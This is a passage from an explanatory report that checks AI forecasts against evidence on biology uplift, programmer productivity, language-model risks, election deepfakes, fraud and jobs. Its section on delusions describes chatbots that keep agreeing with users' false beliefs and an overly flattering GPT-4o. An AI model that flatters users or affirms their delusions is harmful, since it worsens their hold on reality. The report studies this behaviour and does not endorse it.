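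The age of the models is a stronger objection, because companies released four new leading models while the trial was still running. The METR article therefore proposes large trials about twice a year, to check whether the faster benchmark tests are still accurate. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, which is between the estimated costs of two leading biology benchmarks. It also measured how rarely beginners succeed without a model, and later trials can use that result even though the 2025 models are out of date.

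Some evidence suggests that a repeat of the trial would find models more helpful. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that beginners "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a language model, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The institute also found models significantly more helpful than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting experiments. The first finding is compatible with Active Site's result, since four people with models succeeded in that trial, but it does not establish how many more people succeed with a model than without one.

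Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people in the trial, and that they handle badly worded questions better. The forecasters, who did not have this analysis, expected only 7% of people with models to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They agreed closely on the 2026 figure, with half of the answers between 6% and 7.5%.

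Those forecasts may prove too low. If newer models had given a workable plan to all 60 people who requested materials, and the success rate had stayed at 41%, about 25 would have completed the DNA task instead of 12. The number completing all three core tasks might rise by much less, because only 18% of the people with models produced the virus.

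## Programmers' speed: predicted, felt and measured

The biology trials tested beginners, but many people who use language models at work are experienced. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised controlled trial to find out whether AI tools made experienced programmers faster. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that the programmers expected the tools to save time and believed afterwards that they had, but took longer when they used them.

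### How the trial worked

The 16 programmers regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, they had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour to fix bugs and add features that they wanted to work on anyway.

Each programmer listed tasks in advance and forecast how long each would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each one. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, at about two hours each. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in language model, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. For the other tasks, they could use search engines but not generative AI.

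Earlier trials often counted the lines of code or the changes that programmers submitted. Programmers with AI can raise those counts by writing longer code or splitting one change into several, without getting more done. Listing the tasks before the coin flip avoids this problem.

The programmers reported how long they had spent on each task, including corrections after another programmer had reviewed it. They also usually recorded their screens, so the researchers could check whether they had followed the rules. The reported times may be slightly wrong, but they describe work that happened. To say that AI saved half an hour, a programmer has to guess how long the task would have taken without it.

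### Four estimates and a measurement

| Source of the figure | Time with AI allowed | A task that takes an hour without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 48 minutes |
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less | 37 minutes |
| Measurement | 19% more | 71 minutes |

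The confidence interval for the measurement runs from 2% to 39% more time, so the slowdown may have been very small. But the whole interval is far from a 20% saving, so the trial is much stronger evidence that the programmers misjudged the tools than that the tools slowed them down.

Before any adjustment, tasks in the AI group took 34% longer on average. The coin flips had put slightly harder tasks in that group, judging by the programmers' own forecasts, and adjusting for this reduced the slowdown to 19%. Other reasonable calculations also showed a slowdown.

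Although the outside experts had read a detailed description of the trial and could earn money for accuracy, they made larger errors than the programmers. The programmers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, but misjudged how much AI would help. The correlation between their forecast and actual times was about 0.6 both with and without AI, where 1 is a perfect match.

The programmers had little chance to notice this mistake, because they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, and couldn't compare the times. The screen recordings show that, with AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing requests, waiting for answers, checking them and doing nothing visible. Some said that the work took less effort with AI, which might also make it feel shorter.

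A programmer who uses a model every day learns a lot about what it can do and whether it is pleasant to work with, but can't tell from feeling faster whether it saves time. Finding that out requires timing comparable tasks with and without the model.

### What a reader in 2025 could have inferred

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found some evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI, knew their projects extremely well, and worked on large and complex code. The AI's output was unreliable (they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions), and the models lacked background knowledge that nobody had written down. The trial was too small to establish how much each cause contributed. Several would be absent when someone starts a small project or works on unfamiliar code, and Becker and colleagues warned readers not to assume a slowdown in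 those cases.

Studies of other settings available in 2025 pointed to gains. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company that gave a random subset of 4,867 programmers access to an AI coding assistant. Those with access completed about 26% more tasks, and less experienced programmers gained more. The stated standard error implies a 95% interval of about 6% to 46%. If working hours stayed the same, 26% more tasks would mean about 21% less time per task, though the number of tasks can rise without more work getting done. In a controlled experiment in late 2024, Borg (2025) found that AI assistants cut the median time for a task by 30.7%, and by about 60% for people highly skilled at using them.

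A reader in 2025 could therefore reasonably expect little or no gain for experts working on code they knew well with tools similar to those in the trial, but had no good reason to conclude that AI slows programmers down in general. The programmers had shown no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, so a little more practice seemed unlikely to change the result. The trial was weak evidence about agents that carry out a whole task with little supervision, because they work quite differently from a tool that suggests code.

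It was weaker still as evidence about later models, which Becker and colleagues said might speed up programmers in the same setting. The finding about people's judgement was more likely to hold for those models, because people would still not know how long a task would have taken without AI, whichever model they used.

### The follow-up and the missing tasks

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, a month after publishing the first. Ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who came from a wider range of projects, completed more than 800 tasks. According to METR's follow-up of February 2026, AI reduced the returning programmers' time by an estimated 18%, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new programmers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

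Both intervals include zero, so neither result establishes a gain. The returning programmers' interval also overlaps slightly with that of the first trial, and the ten who came back may have differed from the six who did not. Still, the 18% estimate is close to the 20% saving that the programmers had wrongly believed they were making a few months earlier. The 19% slowdown probably no longer applied in 2026.

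METR considered the new data unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

An invented example shows how this lowers the measured gain. A programmer has ten tasks. Eight take 5 hours each without AI and 4.5 hours with it, a saving of 10%. The other two take 20 hours each without AI and 4 hours with it. All ten would take 80 hours without AI and 44 with it, a saving of 45%. If the programmer submits only the first eight, the trial will measure a saving of 10%. Assigning tasks by coin flip still allows a fair comparison among the submitted tasks, but the tasks where AI helps most are missing.

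Refusals have the same effect. If a second programmer who works twice as fast with AI on everything declines to join, the trial will still measure 10%, although the two programmers together would save more than 45%. As people come to depend more on a tool, fewer will agree to work without it. By July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) had written that programmers' preference for AI made such a trial impossible.

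The experiment had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably increased the refusals. Some programmers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they mostly abandoned the longest tasks, the average time measured without AI would be too short. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they could not say how long a task had taken.

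METR thinks the true saving was probably larger than the estimates and that programmers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it regards the data as very weak evidence of how much more. Counting all the hours saved on the missing tasks, however, can make AI look more useful than it is. In the example, the programmer might never have spent 20 hours on either of the two large tasks without AI, so finishing one in 4 hours doesn't necessarily add 16 hours' worth of value.

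### What people say AI is worth to them

METR's survey of May 2026 asked 349 programmers, researchers, founders and other technical workers about value as well as speed, because the two can differ. Suppose someone spends a tenth of a working week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI, and the rest on work that AI doesn't affect. The same output would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks without AI, so this person seems almost four times as fast. But if the website hardly matters, the week's work is worth little more than a week's work without AI.

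The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimate of value was 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on the question's wording. Asked about three dates in the same wording, respondents estimated 1.3 times as much value for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

The survey doesn't confirm that these gains were real. The remembered figure of 1.3 is close to what the programmers in the first trial believed at the time. They thought they were taking 20% less time, which means working 1.25 times as fast, but they were actually slower. METR warns that survey results are "not necessarily grounded in reality". Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and they may have had unusual views about AI. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two measures of value. METR could look at the public work of two of them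 and was confident both had exaggerated.

METR's own staff reported lower gains than any other group. Knowing about the gap between felt and measured speed may have made them more realistic, or it may have influenced them too much. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. It would like to survey the same people again, which would allow a comparison between the forecast for 2027 and their later answers, though both would still be perceptions. In a July 2026 report, METR again recommended great caution about such answers, including a roughly fourfold gain reported in the documentation for Anthropic's Mythos Preview model.

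### Records of output

Records of finished work don't depend on anyone's memory, but researchers must decide what to count. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) found 187 measures in research on AI coding assistants, while a typical study used only five. It concludes that the assistants can help, but the evidence doesn't support a simple answer for every setting.

The amount of code is easy to misread. Anthropic reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa used a standard economic formula to estimate what this implies for research output. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI speeds up nothing else, the formula gives an increase by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. But AI may also produce longer code for the same purpose. In METR's first trial, programmers wrote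 somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. Correcting for this and for smaller gains on important code lowers Kwa's estimate to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa's best guess is about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

More code also doesn't necessarily lead to more finished software. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used data from 718 firms to compare those that had adopted AI tools with those that had not yet adopted them. After firms adopted coding agents, their programmers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes. The number of tasks that resulted in working software did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Colleagues still had to review the code, which took longer because more of it needed corrections. The data end in March 2026. They include employees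 who didn't use the agents, so the gains may have been larger among regular users.

### Comparing one model with another

Few programmers are now willing to work without AI, but researchers can compare a newer model with an older one instead. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, describes a pilot trial that randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had the same task, which was to speed up a program that trains a language model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. Because everyone had an AI model and the same task, nobody had a reason to refuse or withhold work. But the pilot covers only one task, and it had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much either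 model helps.

On 12 June 2026 a US export control directive cut off access to Fable 5 for 19 days. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 programmers who had been using it. Most of them switched to Opus 4.8, which had scored about 11 points lower on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. The share of their proposed changes that were added to a project within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher when they had Fable 5, with an interval from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher. The programmers proposed about five changes a day before, during and after the ban.

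Hua's result doesn't necessarily contradict METR's pilot, because the two compared Fable 5 with different models and measured different things. Before Fable 5 came out, about 93% of the programmers' changes were already entering projects within a week, so that share had little room to rise. In a sample that Hua checked, programmers had approved their own changes in 95% of cases, usually without anyone else's review. A better model could save these programmers hours of work, or improve their code, without affecting the share of changes that enter projects within a week.

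## The 2021 list of language-model risks, checked against later events

Forecasts of harm are harder to score than forecasts of test results or working speed, because many have no date or number and people may disagree about whether the harm has happened. One influential example is *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), which lists 21 risks that researchers at DeepMind drew up between autumn 2020 and summer 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. The paper marks each risk "observed" or "anticipated" and sorts them into six areas: discrimination and toxic language, leaks of sensitive information, misinformation, malicious uses, harms from talking to chatbots, and effects on the economy and the environment.

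### What the labels meant

The 2021 list classed eleven risks as "observed", meaning that they were well-documented problems that needed a solution. One was the repetition of stereotypes. In one set of tests, GPT-3 linked "Muslim" with "terrorist" 23% of the time. The other ten risks were "anticipated", meaning that researchers still had to find out how likely they were and when they would be a significant concern. They included disinformation, fraud and damage to creative work.

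*Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), the final version of the list, defined the labels differently. A risk was "observed" if there was evidence of it in language models, and "anticipated" if there was none yet but it seemed likely enough to deserve attention. Researchers could therefore count a risk as observed after a demonstration that harmed nobody.

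Two risks changed labels. Disinformation moved from anticipated to observed, and unequal access to the benefits of language models moved from observed to anticipated, although a table in the same paper still cites evidence for it. The paper's stated total is also 21 risks, but it has headings for only 20, ten under each label. The labels are therefore best read as the researchers' judgements rather than the results of a fixed test.

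No entry has a date or a probability, so none is strictly a forecast. Weidinger and colleagues expected more of the anticipated risks to be observed over time, but a risk that was never observed could stay on the list as anticipated indefinitely, so the list could be clearly wrong only if it left out something important.

In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues deliberately excluded harms from training models, such as poor working conditions for the people who label data, and risks that depend on one specific application. They also excluded capabilities several years away and models that handle images or sound as well as text. They warned that they had probably missed risks that would become apparent only over time.

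To check an entry against later events, one can ask whether people have used models in the way it describes, whether anyone was harmed as a result, and whether there would have been less harm without the models. Evidence of use is the easiest to find, and evidence that models caused the harm is the hardest.

### Cheaper disinformation

Weidinger and colleagues thought models might make disinformation cheaper, for instance by generating hundreds of texts from which a person could choose the best. They thought the biggest danger was false "majority opinions", created by filling websites with artificial comments. But they noted that some experts expected human writers to remain cheaper, and they were unsure whether propagandists had any reason to invest in models.

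The evidence behind the new label in 2022 came mainly from demonstrations. A student had used GPT-3 to write a blog post that reached first place on Hacker News, a website where readers vote on technology stories, and few readers noticed that a model had written it. In another study, people could not tell a model's fake news from fake news written by humans. These results showed that models could write text that passed as human, but not that any propagandist was using them to do it.

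By 2026 there was evidence of real campaigns. That October, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were trying to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how the operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write their articles, some of which legitimate outlets published.

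This case is close to what the 2021 list described. It shows that operatives used a language model this way and did some harm, since editors printed false stories under invented names. It doesn't show that readers changed their minds. It is also weak evidence about cost, because a few human writers could have produced 100 articles too. OpenAI found the operation because the operatives used its own product. A group that runs a freely available model on its own computers would leave OpenAI no such record, so reports of this kind cover only some of these operations.

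### The 2024 and 2026 US elections

Many people expected the 2024 US presidential election to be the "first AI election". The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) describes experts' warnings of a flood of deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) and fabricated evidence of fraud. US intelligence officials also declassified reports on foreign groups already experimenting with the technology. None of these warnings, as The Fulcrum describes them, specified how many fakes would amount to a flood.

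The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, later put spending on AI-generated ads in the 2024 election cycle at only $50,000. By that measure there was no flood. But the figure covers only advertising, so it could miss fake recordings posted on social media or sent to voters by phone, as well as operations like the Iranian one. It also includes only ads that the project recognises as AI-generated, and a script that a model wrote for a human actor would look like any other. The $50,000 is therefore good evidence that campaigns had not yet spent much on AI-generated ads, but weak evidence about fakes in general.

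Two years later, campaigns were spending far more. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) counted at least 164 ads made or enhanced with AI by early September. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) put the October count at 220 ads worth more than $137 million. After the vote, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) gave a total more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure.

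The project called its October estimate "almost certainly" too low, because AI is difficult to detect. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, so labels were little help. The Brennan Center, a policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. They consistently rejected conspiracy theories about elections, but Ahmed, who worked on the study, reports that most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves. In 2022, Weidinger and colleagues had cited a more hopeful result: the best detector of fake news written by a model called Grover was Grover itself. That result was about text, so it doesn't contradict the later finding, but it was a poor guide to how well chatbots would recognise fakes in 2026.

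Poor detection cannot explain the growth in spending. If the project had found only a tenth of the 2024 spending on AI advertising, the true amount would have been $500,000. Assuming the 2026 total is complete, spending would still have grown about 370-fold. Poor detection could account for the whole increase only if the project had missed more than 99.9% of the 2024 spending.

Most of this money probably paid for showing the ads rather than making them, since spending averaged about $620,000 per ad in October. The total therefore shows how willing campaigns were to rely on AI-generated material, but not how much money AI saved them.

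It also doesn't show whether the ads worked. Deck reports that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of them, and Republicans then lost heavily. The Democrat James Talarico, one of the candidates who appeared most often in deepfakes, won the Senate race in Texas (Javaid, 2026, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*). These results make a very large effect unlikely, but a smaller one could easily go unnoticed. For example, the fakes could cut a candidate's winning margin from five points to three without changing the winner. Campaigns that expect to lose may also be more willing to try provocative ads, which would make the ads look less effective than they are.

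A randomised controlled trial of the ads would be better evidence than the election results. Two weeks after the vote, Bode and Groome (2026) wrote in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that fundamental questions about AI's effectiveness in elections remained open.

The warnings about 2024 were therefore early by roughly one election, at least for the use of AI in advertising. The $50,000 was a poor guide to campaigns' interest in the technology two years later. Whether the warnings were right about the effect on voters is still unknown. Strictly speaking, most of these ads also fall outside the 2021 list, because deepfakes require models that produce images or sound.

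Voters also ask chatbots about elections. Xinhua reports a survey in which one in five voters planned to use AI to look into a race, and about two in five had already received election information from an AI search summary. Only 1% considered AI their most credible source. Political groups on the left and right now study what models say about candidates, and one group on the left recommends ways to change those answers. The 2021 list covers models that give false answers and people who use models to write propaganda, but it has no separate entry for people who try to influence a model's answers to reach its users.

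### Fraud and targeted manipulation

Sending a million scam emails was already cheap in 2021, so Weidinger and colleagues didn't expect models to reduce that cost. They thought models might make scams more effective by writing personal messages and keeping a conversation going for several rounds. Most scammers automated the opening message but had to take over once a victim answered. A model that continued the conversation could find the most gullible people before a human spent any time on them. A criminal could also train a model on someone's past messages and use it to impersonate that person to a colleague or relative.

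The 2022 version still listed fraud as "anticipated", but that label is out of date because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes scams among well-documented harms. The evidence shows that people use AI for fraud and that this causes harm, but not how much of the harm would have happened without AI.

The number of AI-assisted scams can be much larger than the number that models added, because fraud is much older than language models. In an invented example, scammers cheat 1,000 people a year without models, then start using models for every message and cheat 1,200. A complete count of AI-assisted scams would list 1,200 victims, although the models added only 200. If investigators recognised the use of AI in a quarter of the cases, they would count 300. Neither count measures the effect of the models. To estimate it, a researcher would need to know how many people the same criminals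 would have cheated without the models.

The same entry in the list covers targeted manipulation. A campaign could simulate how a particular person would react to different messages, then send the one that worked best. The 2026 election ads are not good evidence of this, because at an average of $620,000 each, most of them must have been for large audiences. But a count of ads would not include private messages, so the evidence from the midterms doesn't show how common this kind of manipulation is.

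### Damage to creative work

Weidinger and colleagues' main concern about creative work was that a model might produce a story, article or melody different enough from an artist's work to be legal, but similar enough for people to buy or read it instead. Artists could then lose income even if no one infringed their copyright. The 2021 report also mentioned that cheap substitutes could give more people access to creative and educational material.

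At the time, the evidence consisted of fiction imitating Neil Gaiman and Terry Pratchett, which people had written with GPT-3, and poems imitating Robert Frost and Maya Angelou, written with its weaker predecessor, GPT-2. Nobody had shown that an author had lost a sale, and the risk was still classed as "anticipated" in 2022.

Events in 2026 provide some evidence that models can now produce acceptable substitutes for human work. Editors published articles by ChatGPT, believing reporters had written them, and political campaigns paid large sums to show AI-generated videos to voters.

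This still doesn't show that journalists or film-makers earned less. Campaigns may have made additional ads because production was cheap, without hiring fewer people for their other ads. Even if creative workers' incomes fell, the models might not be the cause, because advertising budgets and readers' habits change too. Researchers can better estimate the models' effect by comparing work that models do well with similar work that they do badly. For example, if freelancers' income from short marketing texts falls by 30% after a new model comes out, and their income from interviews falls by 10%, the model may account for about 20 percentage points of the fall in marketing income. This assumes that the two would otherwise have changed at the same rate.

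### Chatbots that reinforce delusions

During 2025, journalists and doctors reported on people whose delusions worsened during long conversations with chatbots that agreed with them. The 2021 list includes several parts of this problem separately. In one invented conversation, an anxious user seeks therapy from a chatbot that pretends to be a qualified therapist. Another entry covers the risk that a model can make people more confident in unfounded opinions, and a third covers chatbots that agree when a user introduces a harmful stereotype. No entry describes a chatbot that keeps agreeing with a user's false beliefs until the user loses touch with reality.

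The list's explanation of misinformation also fits these cases badly. Weidinger and colleagues expected false statements because models learn which sentences are likely, and a likely sentence can be false. In the cases from 2025, the false belief often came from the user. A model that answers factual questions correctly can still encourage such a belief if its developer trained it to please people. This problem became well known after OpenAI released an overly flattering version of GPT-4o.

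One reason for the gap is that when the list was written, few people had talked to a capable chatbot for hours at a time. Weidinger and colleagues noted that there was little research on how people interact with powerful chatbots. The 2022 version excluded specific applications, such as chatbots for psychotherapy. But people can also use a general-purpose chatbot for therapy, as the list's own example shows.

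The individual reports show that the harm occurs, but not how many delusions chatbots cause. Leading AI systems have about 700 million weekly users. If one in 10,000 users developed a first psychosis each year for unrelated reasons, that would be 70,000 people, some of whom would talk to a chatbot about their beliefs. Researchers would need to compare heavy users with similar people who rarely use chatbots. They would also need to check whether symptoms began before the heavy use, because people who are becoming ill may start to use chatbots more, which would make chatbots look more harmful than they are.

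### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Some forecasts of harm are self-defeating because people believe them and prevent the harm. One possible example is researchers' warning, repeated for years, that programs which learn from past decisions would discriminate against minorities, for instance in hiring or lending. Some ethicists argue that the harm has so far been smaller than those warnings gave reason to fear, because the researchers exposed the biases early, developed ways to reduce them and persuaded organisations not to use the worst systems.

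The 2021 report describes a case that fits this account. Amazon trained a program to rank job applicants by their CVs, and it learned from the company's past hiring to mark down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Developers corrected that fault, but the program still favoured men. Amazon had a use for the program but abandoned it because of this bias. If Amazon had used it to choose applicants, it would probably have harmed women.

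A single case can't show that warnings are the reason few cases of harm have been documented. There would also be few documented cases if the harm was never likely on a large scale, or if it happened without anyone noticing, since rejected applicants rarely learn how a program ranked them.

Some evidence can show whether precautions prevented a predicted harm or the warnings were exaggerated. Researchers can run the original system, without its corrections, on old applications and see whom it would have rejected. They can look for dated records showing that a company changed its plans because of a warning. They can also compare companies that took precautions with similar ones that did not. If serious bias appears at one in ten of the careful companies and six in ten of the careless ones, the precautions probably prevented a lot of harm. If it appears at one in ten of both, the warnings were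 probably exaggerated, or the precautions didn't work and the problem was rare anyway. Auditors would have to examine all the companies equally thoroughly, because careful companies may find more bias by looking for it.

Comparing the 2024 election with the next midterms gives little support to the idea that warnings prevented a flood of AI-generated ads in 2024. People repeated the warnings before the midterms, yet campaigns spent $187 million on such ads and mostly didn't disclose the use of AI. Better tools, or campaigns' growing familiarity with them, seem more likely to explain the difference. Warnings may still have limited other kinds of fakes in 2024, which the advertising figures don't cover.

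Forecasters can reduce this problem by stating what they expect both with and without safeguards, as the biosecurity specialists did when they estimated the risk of an epidemic. Only one of the two conditions can come true, so the other forecast remains untested. But if governments introduce the safeguards and no epidemic follows, that outcome does not count against the forecast that assumed no safeguards.

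## Jobs: estimates of exposure and records of employment

The best-known figures on AI and jobs estimate exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that a model could speed up, whether or not anyone uses it that way. They don't describe what happens to jobs when a model saves workers time. Employers may then need fewer workers, get more done with the same number, or give them other work.

### How researchers rated tasks for exposure

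Many later studies use the estimates in *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Eloundou and colleagues started with O\*NET, a US government database of 19,265 tasks for 1,016 occupations. People familiar with language models rated the work's exposure, and so did an early version of GPT-4. A task counts as directly exposed if ChatGPT could at least halve the time a person needs for it without lowering the quality. It counts as exposed through software if ChatGPT alone couldn't do that but a program built on a language model could. All other tasks are unexposed.

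An occupation's score counts each directly exposed task as one and each task exposed through software as a half. By this measure, about 80% of US workers are in occupations where at least 10% of the tasks are exposed, and 19% are in occupations where more than half are. In the human raters' scores, the 19% falls to 3% if only direct exposure counts, and rises to 49% if tasks exposed through software count in full.

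Most of the raters had no experience of the work they were judging, which Eloundou and colleagues admit may have biased the results. Barbers scored as fairly exposed because the method gives little weight to how important each task is to the job.

The ratings are not forecasts of job loss. Eloundou and colleagues do not predict when anyone will build or adopt the software, and their measure doesn't separate tasks where a model would help a worker from tasks where it would replace one. Because the measure includes no date or employment figure, no later change in employment could prove it wrong.

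### From exposure to employment in one occupation

At a hypothetical insurance company, a hundred clerks each work 40 hours a week, divided equally between ten tasks. Two tasks, drafting letters and summarising reports, are directly exposed. Four more, such as checking claims against policies, are exposed through software and count half. The other four, which include visiting damaged houses, are unexposed. The occupation's exposure is therefore (2 + 4 × 0.5) / 10, or 40%, but many other factors can affect how many clerks the company employs.

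The company has bought software for only one of the four tasks that need it, so the clerks can use a model for three tasks, which take 12 hours a week. Only half of the clerks do so, which makes the average six hours. The raters assumed that a model would halve the time, but the clerks have to check its work and save only a quarter. The average saving is 1.5 hours a week, or 3.75%.

Across a hundred clerks, that is 150 hours, almost four people's working week. If the number of claims stays the same, the company can manage with about 96 clerks, perhaps by not replacing the next four who leave. If faster service brings in 4% more claims, the company needs all hundred clerks, and with 10% more claims it needs about 106. Someone who knew only the 40% could not tell whether the company would cut jobs or add them.

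### How exposure came to be read as job loss

News outlets have often presented exposure as a prediction of job losses. In March 2026, Anthropic published *Labor market impacts of AI*, which compares what models could do in each occupation with what people use its Claude models for. Outlook Business covered it under the headline *What Jobs Will AI Replace?* Fortune ran the headline *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace*, which also described a "Great Recession for white-collar workers" as "absolutely possible" (Angelo, 2026). Anthropic had mentioned such a recession as an example of a change large enough for its method to detect. It had not estimated how likely one was, and it had found no clear rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers.

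The researchers' wording made this reading easier. Eloundou and colleagues wrote of workers whose tasks models could "affect", and Anthropic described its measure as one of "displacement risk".

Earlier research on offshoring also gave reason for caution about estimates of exposure. According to Anthropic, a prominent study classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable to being moved abroad, but a decade later employment in most of those jobs was still growing healthily.

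### What people use AI for at work

To measure observed exposure, Anthropic counts a task as covered if a model could speed it up in theory and enough people use Claude for it at work. Authorising a repeat prescription, for example, counts as fully exposed in theory, but Anthropic has not seen people use Claude for it. Tasks that people hand over completely get full weight, and tasks where Claude only assists get half. In computer and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure is 94%, but observed exposure is 33%. Programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%, while 30% of workers are in occupations with no observed exposure.

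Theoretical exposure therefore overstates current use by a wide margin, though probably by less than these figures suggest. Anthropic's records cover only Claude, so they miss work that people do with other companies' models. The theoretical ratings date from 2023 and may be too low for 2026 models.

Another weakness is that AI companies usually don't know a user's occupation and have to infer the task from the conversation. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, point out that this method tends to put too many conversations into generic activities that many occupations share. They asked workers directly instead. A summary with the same title from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis (2026) gives the answers of nearly 14,000 US workers between August 2025 and May 2026. In more than 80% of occupations, at least one worker in five used AI on the job, but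 fewer than 3% of tasks were done with AI by more than half of the people who perform them.

Exposure scores explained about half of the variation in AI use between occupations. They predicted that 61% of medical secretaries would use AI, but only 16.8% did, perhaps because medical secretaries handle private records. Among laundry and dry-cleaning workers, 49% used AI, about twice the predicted share. The scores were also poor at predicting which individuals would use AI, since people with the same job often differed.

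### The panel's forecast of AI-assisted hours

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel what share of US work hours people would spend using generative AI, as measured by the St. Louis Fed's survey or a similar one. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* gives the experts' median forecasts as 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030. Todd reports that the measured figure at the end of 2025 was 5.7%. (Todd calls it a share of work tasks, but the question was about hours.)

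The experts' forecast looks too low, and so was the figure they started from. Murphy and colleagues explain that the survey showed panel members a figure of 2% for November 2024, which the economists who produced it later revised to 4.1%. The experts expected the share to double by the end of 2025, but it grew only about 1.4-fold, from 4.1% to 5.7%, so they overestimated how fast AI use would grow even though they underestimated how much people were using it.

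The measurement is also rough. Workers report how many days they used AI and roughly how long each day. Because answers such as "15 to 59 minutes" cover a wide range, the economists can calculate only lower and upper limits for the total. For November 2024, the revised limits were 1.6% and 6.6%, and 4.1% is their midpoint. CFO Dive reports that the economists called their first estimate, from 0.5% to 3.5%, "highly speculative". If the limits for the end of 2025 are similarly far apart, the panel's 4% may lie between them.

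The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* puts the share of work hours assisted by AI at 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. If the share keeps rising by 0.6 points every six months, it will reach about 8% at the end of 2027, in line with the experts' forecast, but only about 12% at the end of 2030. Workers also reported that AI saved them 2.2% of their hours, or 53 minutes in a 40-hour week. That figure deserves some doubt, because the programmers in METR's first trial believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

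### Three comparisons of employment, pay and hours

To find out whether AI has changed employment, researchers compare workers who are more likely to be affected by it with workers who are less likely to be. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from ADP, a US payroll company. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) used surveys and official records from Denmark. Anthropic used a US government survey of households.

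| Study | Sample | Period | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month | January 2021 to June 2026 | People aged 22–25 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and in the other three | Employment in the exposed occupations 19% lower than if it had kept pace |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | About 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 exposed occupations | Before and after ChatGPT's release, up to December 2024 | Chatbot users and non-users, and workplaces that do and don't encourage use | No effect larger than 2% on pay or hours |
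| Anthropic | Respondents to the national household survey | 2016 to early 2026 | The most exposed quarter of workers and the 30% with no exposure | No clear difference in unemployment |

In the payroll study, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. The 19% shortfall means that employment in the exposed group was about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. The gap arose because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more.

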